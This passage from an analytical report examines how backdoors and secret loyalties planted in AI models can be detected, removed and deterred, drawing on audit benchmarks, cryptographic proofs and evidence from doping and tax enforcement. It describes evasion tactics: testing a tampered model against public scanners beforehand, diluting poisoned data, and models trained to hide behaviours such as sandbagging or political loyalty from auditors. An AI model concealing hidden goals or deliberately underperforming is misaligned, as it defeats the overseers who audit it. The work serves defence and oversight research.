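In the main example, a backdoored model quoted Lord Voldemort when a user seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The test used the same 518 groups of ten prompts for every suspect model, with each group on its own subject. None of the groups contained the exact trigger. The group about Harry Potter ranked first on one of the two measures of difference. Another group, in which users were obsessed with other fictional worlds, also scored unusually high. An auditor who saw both groups near the top could probably work out the trigger.

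Haselhorst and colleagues tested 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, and the other four had different hidden behaviours, such as deliberately doing badly on tests. They scored each ranked list of groups by how near the top the relevant groups came, with 1 for a perfect order. The lists for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, whereas random orders averaged 0.16 to 0.31. The method did poorly on a Chinese model suspected of political censorship, ranking neither of the two relevant groups in the top ten.

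The method ranks subjects for a person to investigate and gives no verdict on the model, so these figures are not sensitivities. Every list has a top subject, even the list for a clean model, and about 26 of the 518 groups will always be in the top 5%. Haselhorst and colleagues also had some of the groups written to be close to a trigger, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would include something similar.

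They tested the premise of Microsoft's scanner, that a model memorises its poisoned examples, on one of their backdoored models and found only weak evidence for it. About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, compared with half in most of Microsoft's tests, which may explain why their result differed from Microsoft's. One backdoor is not enough to refute the premise, but the 88% figure may be too high for backdoors planted with less data.

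Microsoft's method suits arbitrary strings that the model has memorised, whereas activation matching needs a trigger with a meaning, because a random string has no related subjects that might appear in the ranking. Activation matching does not depend on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found that it could even strengthen the faint traces of memorised data.

#### Recognising a trigger in use

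Detectors that monitor prompts can achieve near-perfect scores, but they have an easier task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes a simple classifier that uses a model's activations to separate prompts that would set off a backdoor from ordinary ones. It achieved a ROC-AUC above 0.99, although the examples used to build it did not contain the trigger. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers who knew the trigger achieved near-perfect separation in models that switched to French or German when it appeared.

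Both detectors classify prompts rather than models, so they can raise an alarm only when somebody enters the trigger. They would not help an auditor who has to approve a model before release and doesn't know the trigger. They could still stop a backdoor when its owner tries to use it, which would keep the owner from benefiting.

### Hidden goals and loyalties

To find a secret loyalty, a tester has to work out what the model is trying to achieve, and there may be no trigger to look for. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 models for practising this kind of audit, all from one model with 70 billion weights. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, including a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, opposition to AI regulation, and flattery. They made four models for each behaviour, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two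 ways of training the model not to confess.

The auditor was an AI model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, instructed to find the planted behaviour. It questioned the suspect model, sometimes with an extra tool, until it had written 25,000 tokens. It then had to make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if another AI model judged at least one guess to be right. The auditor did 16 runs on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 runs per tool.

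The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with no extra tool and in 58.0% with the best tool. In that tool, a helper model wrote the openings of many different texts, and the suspect model continued them as plain text instead of as a chat. This may reveal information that a model has learned not to mention to users.

Tools that read or changed the suspect model's activations were less useful overall. One tool meant to make the suspect more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%. It often made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time on these false leads. Other tools produced good evidence, but the auditor ignored or misread it.

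Success rates differed greatly depending on whether a model had learned its behaviour from documents describing it or from conversations demonstrating it. The average across all tools was highest, at 51.3%, for models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. For models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the average was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain questioning by more than about two percentage points. The headline figure of 58.0% therefore depends heavily on the mixture of models in the benchmark.

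The detection rate also depends on the behaviour. Using plain questions alone, the auditor found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of deferring to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Repeated runs would help much less than one would expect from the average, as with the tests that always miss the same kinds of tampering.

#### One right guess in ten

A success in AuditBench is different from a correct alarm, because the auditor knew there was something to find and could succeed with nine of its ten guesses wrong. A developer with the same list would have to investigate all ten guesses without knowing whether any was right. None of the 56 models was clean, so the benchmark provides no false-positive rate. An auditor with the same instructions would presumably make ten guesses about a clean model too.

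Suppose, optimistically, that investigators could check all ten guesses and confirm the right one 90% of the time. If every model were audited and the chances of attribution and a penalty were the same as before, a sensitivity above 41% would deter the miller's employee. The best tool's average of 58.0% is high enough, but the average for the hardest models is 22.2%, and a tamperer can choose a training method that makes the audit harder.

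#### Loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, tested audits on models that favoured a particular politician only in narrow circumstances. The auditors could question the models but not look inside them. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew, from only that a model might have a hidden objective to the politician's name and when the loyalty appeared.

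The tests used five fixed sets of questions and prompts, with 30 answers for each combination of model, method and level of auditor knowledge. Auditors who didn't know the principal had a 0% success rate for every model and method, even when they knew the circumstances that activated the loyalty. When auditors knew the principal but not the circumstances, between 0% and 17% of the answers revealed the loyalty.

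That 17% means that five of one model's 30 answers to direct questions exposed its loyalty, so an auditor who read all 30 would have had good reason to investigate. When the auditor knew the principal's name, at least one of the five methods exposed each of the three main models. The loyalty was harder to find in three other models, whose poisoned training data had been diluted with ordinary conversations. Two of them each revealed it in one answer out of 150, and the third revealed it in none.

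Auditors could list plausible beneficiaries and test a model for loyalty to each. Lamerton and Roger tried something similar by substituting four other politicians for the real principal. When the auditors also knew the activating circumstances, 18% of answers showed loyalty to the real principal, compared with 4% to 8% for the others. But when an automated auditing program called Petri was given only the name, its results were about the same for the real principal and the substitutes. Auditors may therefore need to list possible activating circumstances as well as suspects. With 50 suspects, 20 possible circumstances and 20 conversations for each pair, an auditor would need 20,000 conversations per model.

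The auditor would also need a clean model for comparison. When Petri was given both the principal and the circumstances, people who read its transcripts saw loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models, but also in 70% of audits of one model that had no loyalty training. The test conversations were so extreme that a small, ordinary model could look loyal just by going along with the user.

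Screening the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger randomly sampled 100 conversations from each of three datasets and had an AI model rate each one from 1 to 5 for how worrying it was.

| Share of the data that was poisoned | Conversations with the top rating | Of these, poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 |

The last column shows how often a top rating was right, not what share of the poisoned conversations the screening caught. A random sample of 100 from the first dataset would contain 12 or 13 poisoned conversations, so five correct flags suggest a sensitivity of about 40%. The other two datasets give roughly 50% and 30%. Each sample also had two false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 2%.

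A sensitivity of 40% per conversation is plenty when there are thousands of poisoned conversations and one confirmed find is enough to start an investigation. But this method works only if the developer has kept the data and the poisoned conversations look suspicious to a reader. Someone who downloads a finished model usually has no access to its training data and can use only the kinds of test that did badly here.

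### What a flag means when tampering is rare

Most of these experiments provide little data on false alarms, which matter more as tampering becomes rarer. Suppose ten of 10,000 models have been tampered with, and a scanner flags 88% of tampered models, the rate Microsoft measured, and 1% of clean ones. It will flag about nine tampered models and 100 clean ones, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

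In general, if π is the share of models that contain tampering, β the sensitivity and φ the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)φ)

The table applies this to 10,000 models, always with a sensitivity of 88%.

| Tampered models | False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 20% | 9 | 1,998 | 0.4% |
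| 10 | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| 5,000 | 1% | 4,400 | 50 | 99% |

The last row has the same mix of tampered and clean models as TrojAI's street-sign collection. If a scanner that is right 99% of the time on that mix were used where one model in a thousand is tampered with, 92% of the models it flagged would be clean. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented because nobody knows how common planted behaviour is, but the real share is surely far below half.

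The first row uses the highest false-positive rate that is reasonably compatible with Microsoft's results on 13 clean models. Researchers would have to scan about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show with similar confidence that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

The number of false alarms would be a serious burden for a site that distributes other people's models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, scanning the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face would produce about 33,000 false alarms. At the same rate, a developer that scans 20 of its own checkpoints a year would get one every five years, and could investigate each alarm thoroughly. But an alarm at the developer would be no more likely to be correct than one on Hugging Face, unless tampering were more common inside the company.

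A second test can help separate correct alarms from false ones. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about eight of the nine correct alarms but only one of the 100 false ones. Running the same scanner twice wouldn't achieve this. Alarms are easier to check when the test produces a trigger, since investigators can enter it and watch what the model does. If the model then sends passwords to a stranger, it has almost certainly been tampered with, but if it only becomes ruder, the cause may be an accident of training.

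### Detection rates and their conditions

The results below use different measures, so a higher number doesn't necessarily mean a better test.

| Test | Tested on | What the tester had or knew | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input analysis in TrojAI (Reese and colleagues) | Detectors of malicious PDF files | Similar models to practise on | ROC-AUC of up to 0.99 |
| Microsoft's scanner, fixed output (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | 41 tampered and 13 clean models, one trigger | Model files and a check for fixed outputs | 36 of 41 found, no false alarms |
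| Microsoft's scanner, insecure code | 6 tampered models | Model files and a check for insecure code | 5 of 6 found |
| Trying tokens from a list (Hughes and colleagues) | 28 combinations of model and attack | The bad behaviour, the trigger's position, and a list that included the trigger | Trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 |
| Activation matching (Haselhorst and colleagues) | 8 backdoored models | Model files and a public model assumed to be clean | Ranking scores of 0.40 to 0.85 (random: 0.16 to 0.31), no verdict |
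| AI auditor (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 56 models, all with a hidden behaviour | That there was something to find | One of ten guesses right in 35.5% of runs, or 58.0% with the best tool |
| Fixed questions, principal unknown (Lamerton and Roger) | Models loyal to one politician | At most, the circumstances that activated the loyalty | 0% of answers |
| Fixed questions, principal known | The same models | The principal's name | 0% to 17% of answers |
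| Screening of training data | 100 conversations from each of three datasets | The training data | 5 of 7, 3 of 5 and 1 of 3 top-rated conversations poisoned |

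## Attackers who know the tests, and discovery years later

In most benchmarks, nobody adjusts the tampered models after seeing a test's result. A real tamperer may be able to run a public test on the tampered model before anyone else sees the model, then decide whether to go ahead.

Suppose an auditor checks every model using a public test with 60% sensitivity. As in the inspection game, every correct alarm comes in time and leads to the full penalty. An employee who can't try the test in advance expects to lose 21 years' salary by tampering, so the test deters them. An employee who can try it first spends 1 year's salary on preparations and then runs the test. If it flags the model, which happens 60% of the time, the employee drops the plan and loses only the preparation money. The other 40% of the time, the employee goes ahead without risk and gains 10 years' salary. On average, the plan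 is now worth 0.4 × 10 − 1, or 3 years' salary.

When attackers run the auditor's test on their own tampered models first, the ones it would catch give up. The test is no worse than before, but it detects none of the tampered models that still reach the auditor. Its detection rate on a benchmark is therefore the chance of discovery only for tamperers who can't run the test beforehand or don't bother to.

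### A test the tamperer cannot try

Now suppose the auditor also has a private test, which finds 30% of the tampered models that pass the public one. An employee whose model has passed the public test still faces a 30% chance of losing 40 and a 70% chance of gaining 10. The expected payoff is −5, so the private test restores the deterrent even though it is only half as sensitive as the public one.

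Even a 30% chance of discovery is more than the auditor needs. At 15%, going ahead after a pass is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 40, or 2.5. The employee gets that far only 40% of the time, so the opportunity is worth 1 on average, which just covers the preparations. Above 15%, it isn't worth starting. With the earlier, lower chances of confirming an alarm, identifying the employee and imposing a penalty, this threshold rises to about 34%.

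These percentages are for models that have already passed the public test, so the private test has to check for something different. Otherwise it would add no more than running the public test again.

Keeping the test private is also difficult. A website that immediately shows uploaders whether a file has passed lets anyone check files against the scanner, even if the site never publishes it. Inside a company, the people who run the private test are insiders themselves. An outside auditor could hold the test instead and wait to report a result until investigators have followed it up.

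Secrecy makes it harder to show that the test is any good. Employees have only the developer's word, and the developer could be bluffing. An independent body could tamper with some models itself, run the test on them, and publish only the score, much as NIST ran the TrojAI teams' software on models the teams had never seen. Employees would know roughly how good the test is without learning how it works. How people react to unknown odds is a separate, psychological question.

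### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A private test helps only if tampering leaves a trace that the test can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that hires a company to train a model to decide on loan applications. The company plants a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, and sells this service to applicants. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that in some circumstances the bank could not find the backdoor by examining the model.

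Their first result is that if the bank can only send applications to the model and see its decisions, the company can plant an undetectable backdoor in any model, provided that digital signatures are secure. A digital signature is a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without the key, the bank cannot feasibly find even one application on which the backdoored model and the original give different decisions.

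The second result holds even if the bank has the complete model and the training data, but it covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on randomly chosen features and networks with a single hidden layer. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the procedure uses. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, such as finding a faint pattern in a lot of noise.

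"Undetectable" here means that no efficient test can do appreciably better than guessing. A test that flagged 60% of the tampered models would also flag about 60% of the clean ones, so the auditor would learn nothing from an alarm. In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues extended this kind of proof to trained image classifiers, again under a hardness assumption. They urged researchers to work on neutralising backdoors without identifying them.

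These proofs are about classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, so we can infer little from them about the backdoors people have actually planted in language models. Microsoft's scanner found most of those it was tested on. The proofs also cover only what an investigator can learn from the model and, in the second result, its training data. A payment from a loan applicant who benefited, or a log entry showing that somebody replaced the random numbers, could still expose the company. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a customer could supply the random numbers or demand proof that the company generated them properly. That would help only a customer who is buying computing power and already knows how the training should go, because a customer who is paying for expertise has no standard procedure to check against.

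### Reconstructing a trigger rule

According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), a tamperer who works through poisoned data can't get this kind of cryptographic protection. The result concerns poisoned labels, which are the answers attached to training examples. In the marmalade backdoor, the label specifies whether the model should answer a message normally or in rhyme. A trigger rule can be much more complicated than one word. If it covers a whole style of writing, for example, blocking one trigger achieves little because the tamperer can write another, so the defender needs the rule itself.

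The argument is short:

1. The tamperer trains the model on examples with and without the trigger, labelled accordingly.
2. If the backdoor works, the model also responds correctly to messages it has never seen. The training procedure has therefore learned the rule from the examples.
3. A defender who has equally many labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule just as accurately.
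4. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender will fail, but the tamperer will have failed too.

Giving the rule a secret key doesn't help the tamperer, because the key can affect the model only through the labels. The theorem assumes that the defender has the complete model and that no information about the rule reached the model except through the labels. The backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues violate the second assumption, as does Microsoft's Lazarus method, which edits weights directly, so these results are compatible with the theorem.

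Kaneko tested the prediction on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers and the trigger depended on a secret. When the secret was which one of the 16 positions mattered, the tampered models distinguished triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the secret was a set of 16 random multipliers, one for each position, both sides were about 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing. The tampered models had memorised most of their training examples without learning a rule that worked on new ones. The defender was also about as accurate as the tamperer on three attacks from earlier research that were designed to evade particular detectors. The tamperer's average accuracy on these was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was between 80% and 88%.

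None of this shows that anyone can detect a backdoor, and Kaneko says explicitly that the results concern only reconstruction. The defender starts with inputs known to set off the backdoor, and so already knows it exists. In another experiment, Kaneko used a search method to generate likely triggers and labelled them by observing the model's responses. This worked well when the trigger was one or two pieces of text, but usually failed when ten had to appear together. Kaneko also gave the search the planted response to look for, which an auditor facing an unfamiliar model would not know.

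The theorem matters more after a first discovery. If enough users complained about rhymed answers, the developer could reconstruct the marmalade rule, block it, and perhaps work out whom it was meant to serve. This limits how long an owner can keep using a backdoor, but it doesn't help against a backdoor the owner needs only once.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, which they compare to handwashing. Washing removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

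The method comes from an old technique for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose someone has tampered with a program for addition and subtraction so that it gets 7 + 5 wrong. The user picks a random number, say 31, and asks for 7 + 31 and 5 − 31, which are 38 and −26. The program then adds these two answers to get 12, without adding 7 and 5 directly. If the program also makes other mistakes, the user can repeat this with other random numbers and take the most common answer.

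Goldwasser and colleagues proved that something similar works for certain prediction models. Suppose the correct prediction is close to a weighted sum of the inputs, as the price of a house might be if each room and each square metre added a fixed amount. To get a safe prediction for one house, the defender asks the model to price two imaginary houses, chosen at random so that all three lie on a straight line, and extends the line through those two prices to the real house. The defender does this many times and takes the median result. A tamperer could have corrupted the model's answer for the real house, but not its answers for most random houses, because the model would then be noticeably inaccurate.

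The guarantee holds for any sufficiently accurate model, no matter how someone built it, so a tamperer gains nothing by trying the method in advance. This is an advantage over a defence in the 2022 paper that adds random noise to each input, because a tamperer who knows the amount of noise can prepare for it. But the newer method assumes that the true answers follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, and good answers to questions about cooking, for example, surely don't. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques might one day work on real systems.

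Removal of this kind can deter only by denial, which means making the tampering fail. It doesn't identify the tamperer or even reveal whether there was a backdoor. Where the proof applies, the tamperer is almost certain to fail and has no reason to try. Elsewhere, removal would have to work more than 90% of the time to deter the miller's employee, who has no penalty to fear. A developer that cleans a model should also keep the original, which may be the only evidence of what happened.

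### Looking again with better tools

So far, knowledge of the tests has favoured the tamperer, but a tamperer can't try out tests that don't exist yet. If a developer keeps its weights, training data and logs, auditors can re-examine them whenever a better tool or new information becomes available, so a tamperer who has passed every current test can't be sure of passing later ones.

Small yearly chances add up. If h is the chance of discovery in any one year, the chance of discovery within T years is

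1 − (1 − h)^T

A 10% chance of discovery each year compounds to 41% after five years and 65% after ten. Since repeating the same scan adds little, the 10% has to come from new methods, new leads or people who decide to talk. Better scanners would not find a backdoor protected by a hard mathematical problem for as long as the problem stayed hard, though investigators might still use the logs to identify who planted it.

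Late discovery is most dangerous for tamperers who wait. An intelligence service that plants a backdoor and waits five years to use it has a 41% chance of losing it before then, and that chance counts towards the discovery probability, d. But if a tamperer gets the whole gain in the first week, later discovery can only add to the punishment probability, a.

### What retesting found at the Olympics

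Sport has tried this on a large scale. The International Olympic Committee has stored athletes' doping samples since the 2004 Athens Games so that laboratories can retest them, according to its *Olympic Games Re-Analysis Programme*. The time limit was eight years and is now ten.

The biggest completed retesting programme concerns London 2012. Laboratories found seven positives among about 5,000 samples at the time, according to *Institutional initiatives of the International Olympic Committee's anti-doping policies*, a 2026 review. The International Testing Agency (ITA), which now runs the retests, reports in *Re-analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) that laboratories later re-examined 2,727 samples. This led to 73 rule violations, and the IOC withdrew 31 medals. Most cases involved anabolic steroids, detected with a test for long-lasting traces that was not available in 2012.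 Officials had chosen the samples according to risk, so the 73 cases are not an estimate of how many athletes in London were doping.

German Sport University Cologne's *IOC – Retests for Beijing 2008 and London 2012* reports 65 cases from Beijing by August 2017, out of 1,053 retested samples. Weightlifting was the worst affected sport. Kolliari-Turner, Oliver and colleagues (2021), in *Doping practices in international weightlifting*, counted 61 weightlifters caught by retests of samples from the two Games, 34 of them medallists. Two steroids were involved in 58 of the 61 cases. A single new kind of test exposed many people who had made the same choice, and this could also happen to tamperers who all rely on one weakness in today's scanners.

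The delays were long. The ITA reports that in September 2026 a sports court disqualified a wrestler who had finished 15th, over a sample from August 2016.

Retesting can also find nothing. After police broke up a blood-doping ring led by a German doctor, cycling's anti-doping body retested more than 800 samples from 2013 to 2019. L'Équipe's *Aucun positif dans les réanalyses de l'UCI* (2020) reports that all were negative, although the doctor had admitted doping athletes since 2012. The investigators may have picked the wrong riders, or the tests may still have been unable to detect their doping.

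### Whether retesting deters athletes

The ITA says retesting adds to deterrence, but there is little evidence of how much. The ITA (2026) had found only ten positives in its retests from the Rio 2016 Games by January 2026, and the ITA reported another in March, compared with 73 for London. However, the Rio laboratory already had the test that later exposed most of the London cases (ITA, 2023), so retesting had less to add. Athletes may also have stopped doping, or switched to methods that neither the original test nor the retest could detect, and it isn't possible to tell from the figures which explanation is right.

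*The impact of sample retention and further analysis on doping behavior* (Westmattelmann, Sprenger and colleagues, 2025) used a computer simulation because no suitable field data exist. In it, 40% of the artificial athletes weighed the advantages and disadvantages of doping, while the rest followed their peers, obeyed the rules or made mistakes. Ordinary tests caught 20% of the doped athletes tested, and retests became more sensitive the longer the samples had been stored. Over 20,000 runs, more retesting and longer storage both reduced doping, with diminishing returns.

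The effect was small. According to the equation they fitted to the results, going from two retested samples stored for two periods to ten samples stored for eight periods lowers the share of doped athletes by about 1.5 percentage points, from roughly 43% to 42%. The simulation also assumes that many athletes respond to the risk of a sanction, which is the point in question. Westmattelmann and colleagues say that the results are not empirical evidence.

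Athletes' opinions suggest that delayed detection deters less. *Perception of the Current Anti-doping Regime* (Westmattelmann, Dreiskämper and colleagues, 2018) cites an earlier finding that athletes consider later retests only half as much of a deterrent as the risk of prompt detection. Opinions are weaker evidence than behaviour, but the finding gives a rough idea of how much to discount the deterrent effect of delayed discovery.

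### Early gains and late penalties

Suppose the miller's employee has passed every current test, collects the 10 at once and spends 1 on preparations. If every later discovery leads to the full penalty of 40, tampering stops being worthwhile when the chance of that penalty exceeds 9/40, or 22.5%. A 41% chance over five years would be more than enough to deter an employee who minded a penalty in five years as much as one tomorrow.

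Many people don't. The table shows what a 10% yearly chance of discovery amounts to after allowing for delay.

| How the employee treats a later penalty | Records kept for five years | Records kept for ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Counts it in full | 41% | 65% |
| Counts it 10% less for each year of delay | 31% | 42% |
| Counts it half, however long the delay | 20% | 33% |
| Counts it 30% less for each year of delay | 17% | 19% |

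An employee who discounts future penalties by 10% a year is still deterred in both cases. One who gives every late penalty half the weight, like the athletes in the survey, is deterred only by the ten-year archive. A very impatient employee is deterred in neither case, and doubling the storage time barely affects them because the extra penalties are so far away.

All these figures hold only if discovery always leads to punishment. With the earlier chances of identifying the employee (0.4) and imposing a penalty (0.9), the required chance of discovery rises from 22.5% to 62.5%. Only the most patient employee would then be deterred, and only by a ten-year archive. An archive can therefore usefully supplement prompt detection but not adequately replace it.

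Sport has one advantage here, because officials can take back a medal ten years later. But athletes who should have won complain of "lost moments", such as the medal ceremony, that nobody can give back. A court might recover the miller's bribe, but nobody can take back passwords that a backdoor has already sent to a stranger. It makes sense to re-examine models still in use first, since finding tampering in them can prevent further harm. The ITA similarly began its re-examination of the Rio samples with athletes who might compete at the next Games.

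The records must also survive. If there is a 20% chance each year that somebody deletes them, the five-year chance of discovery falls from 41% to 29%. The tamperer, or the tamperer's boss, may have the strongest reason to delete them. In weightlifting, an independent investigation described by Kolliari-Turner and colleagues found that the international federation had deliberately delayed telling 18 athletes about their violations so that they could keep winning medals. Investigators also found 130 samples that nobody had processed. A developer could avoid this problem by depositing copies of its records with an outside body. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has a copy that the supply-chain attacker can't delete, though the attacker's logs and training data may no longer exist.

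Finally, the law may set a deadline for bringing a case. Retesting of the London samples ended in 2020 because the eight-year limit had expired, even though better tests might have found more later. If prosecutors had only five years to bring a tampering case, the last five years of a ten-year archive would add nothing to the threat of prison, though an employer could still dismiss the culprit.

Even a case that starts in time can end too late to matter much. The ITA reports that in April 2026 a sports court ruled against four Russian rowers over steroids in samples from 2014, using data retrieved from a Moscow laboratory. The court banned three of the rowers for two years and three months from April 2021, when the case began, so their bans had expired almost three years before the ruling.

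## How people respond to uncertain odds of being caught

So far, the miller's employee has known the chance of discovery and acted on it. Real employees have to guess, and an audit won't deter them if they think it's unlikely to catch them. This raises two empirical questions: whether people break fewer rules when someone raises their chance of being caught, and whether not knowing that chance deters them further.

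### Certainty and severity

Criminologists have studied deterrence mainly through policing and sentencing. Nagin's review of this research, *Deterrence* (2013), reports that studies of changes in police presence consistently found that more police deter crime, but studies of lengthening already long prison sentences found at most a modest effect. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a companion essay by Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

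After terrorists bombed the main Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police guards outside Jewish institutions across the city. *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks, with little or no effect a block or two away. The guards were there because of terrorism, so local changes in car theft cannot explain where they were posted.

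In the tamperer's calculation, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of attribution. But if tamperers resemble the offenders in these studies, better attribution would deter them more than a proportionally larger penalty. Tyler (2024), summarising the same literature, ranks the speed of punishment below its likelihood but above its severity, which is another reason to expect discoveries made years later to deter little. Tyler adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break rules.

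Police who catch a car thief have a person in custody, but a developer whose scanner finds a backdoor may have no suspect. For AI models, research on the certainty of being caught is therefore closer to evidence about the punishment probability, a, than about the discovery probability, d.

### Experiments with audits

Tax authorities can vary the risk of an audit at random, which separates the effect of the threat from differences between people. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) reports such an experiment with more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. In the first year, the authorities thoroughly audited a random half of them without warning and left the other half alone. A year later they wrote to random members of both halves, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a 50% chance of being audited.

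Both the earlier audits and the letters raised the income people reported, and the letter announcing a certain audit had the larger effect. But the effect was limited to income that taxpayers reported themselves, such as earnings from a side business. Employers and banks report wages and interest directly to the Danish authorities, and people hid less than 1% of that income, compared with roughly 40% of the income only they knew about. This left little evasion of tax on wages and interest for the threat of an audit to deter. A change log kept by an outside company might similarly reduce tampering with a training pipeline.

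A threat can also backfire. In 1995 Minnesota wrote to 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers, telling them it would "closely examine" the returns they were about to file. Blumenthal, Christian and Slemrod, in *Taxpayer response to an increased probability of audit*, report that tax payments by people with low and middle incomes then rose more from the year before than those of a control group. The effect was much stronger among those with more opportunity to evade, as one would expect if the letter deterred evasion.

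Among people with high incomes, however, reported income fell sharply relative to the control group. An earlier version of the study, *The Determinants of Income Tax Compliance* (1998), explains this by treating an audit as a negotiation in which the tax return is the opening bid. Someone with a good accountant who knows that an audit is coming may do best to start by reporting a low income. An employee can't negotiate over a backdoor, but a warning still gives resourceful people time to prepare, and it may not make them more honest.

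#### Roads in Java

The experiment closest to a workplace audit took place in 608 Indonesian villages that were each about to surface a road with public money (Olken 2007, *Monitoring Corruption*). Before construction began, a random selection of villages learned that government auditors would certainly examine their project. The usual chance of an audit was about 4%.

Olken measured theft by estimating what the roads should have cost, rather than relying on people's opinions of how corrupt the projects were. After the roads were finished, engineers dug ten holes in each one to measure how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, while other staff checked local prices and wages. The villages reported spending more than the estimated cost, and Olken treated the difference as stolen. Since some material always blows away or sinks into the ground, the team also built four short test roads to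 find out how much goes missing when nobody steals anything.

About 27.7% of the spending was missing in villages with the usual risk of an audit, compared with 19.2% in villages that expected one. Expecting an audit therefore reduced apparent theft by nearly a third. The estimate is imprecise, since the data are reasonably consistent with a true reduction of anywhere from zero to 17 percentage points. When Olken included small extra works such as culverts, the reduction was 9.1 points, with somewhat stronger evidence.

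Much of the theft continued even though the audits were certain to happen. The auditors reported at least one problem in 90% of the villages, but most of the problems were procedural. In 38% of villages, for example, officials had not followed the rules for buying materials. A missing receipt is suspicious but doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely prosecuted. In the terms of the miller example, coverage rose from 4% to 100%, but the chance of a serious penalty stayed low.

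Officials seem to have feared their neighbours more. The auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting, and the threat of an audit worked best on village heads who faced re-election within two years. Olken estimates that only about 6% of the spending went missing where such heads expected an audit. Engineers at an AI company don't face elections, but those who want to work elsewhere in a small industry also depend on their reputations.

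Officials facing an audit also gave more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken says there may be innocent reasons, such as relatives being easier to supervise. But if the officials were substituting favoritism for theft, an AI developer should expect something similar. An employee who knows that auditors compare checkpoints may tamper with the training data instead.

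### Surveys of employees

There is much more research on deterrence inside companies, but most of it is weaker. *A Meta-Analysis of Deterrence Theory in Information Security Policy Compliance Research* (Trang and Brendel, 2019) combined 35 studies totaling 10,547 observations. Most of the studies asked employees how likely and how severe punishment would be for breaking a security rule, and whether they followed such rules or intended to.

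The combined correlation with compliance was 0.33 for the certainty of formal punishment and 0.29 for its severity, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Perceived certainty is therefore associated with about 11% of the variation in compliance. The two figures are too close to show that certainty matters more than severity in offices, as it seems to for street crime. The correlations for certainty also varied widely between studies, from 0.02 to 0.70.

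Trang and Brendel then separated innocent rule-breaking, such as leaving a computer unlocked, from behaviour that was at least partly malicious.

| Correlation with compliance | Non-malicious behaviour | Partly or wholly malicious behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Severity of punishment | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Certainty of punishment | 0.36 | 0.30 |

The severity of penalties was more closely related to malicious behaviour than to innocent behaviour, and this difference is unlikely to be chance. The difference for certainty was smaller and could easily be chance. Only one of the studies concerned behaviour that Trang and Brendel classed as wholly malicious, which was copying software illegally, so the finding is weak evidence that severe penalties would deter tamperers in particular.

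A correlation also can't show that the threat caused the compliance, because conscientious people may both follow the rules and assume that companies enforce them. Trang and Brendel deliberately excluded experimental results, which might have shown whether the threat was the cause.

*A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022, of which 49 relied entirely on what employees said about themselves. Two used company records, one combined observation with a survey, and one was a meta-analysis. People who say they would obey a rule may still break it, and an employee planning sabotage is unlikely to say so on a questionnaire.

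Still, some of the surveys in that list are relevant to AI companies, which employ many people who are both skilled and principled. In one from 2009, monitoring deterred people with good computer skills less than it deterred others. In another, employees with moderate or strong principles against misusing the internet were less willing to comply when they expected harsh penalties.

*Going beyond deterrence* (2022) examines deliberate computer abuse by insiders. In its model, an organisation's deterrents had no direct effect on abuse, and self-control had a considerably stronger influence. Deterrents did change the effect of instrumental motives, where the abuse is a means to something else such as money, but not the effect of expressive motives such as anger. If the same holds for tampering, an audit might deter an employee who has been bribed but not one with a grudge.

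### Not knowing the odds

The tax letters stated the odds of an audit, or came close to it. A developer could instead keep the odds of discovery vague. Many people dislike ambiguity, which means not knowing the odds.

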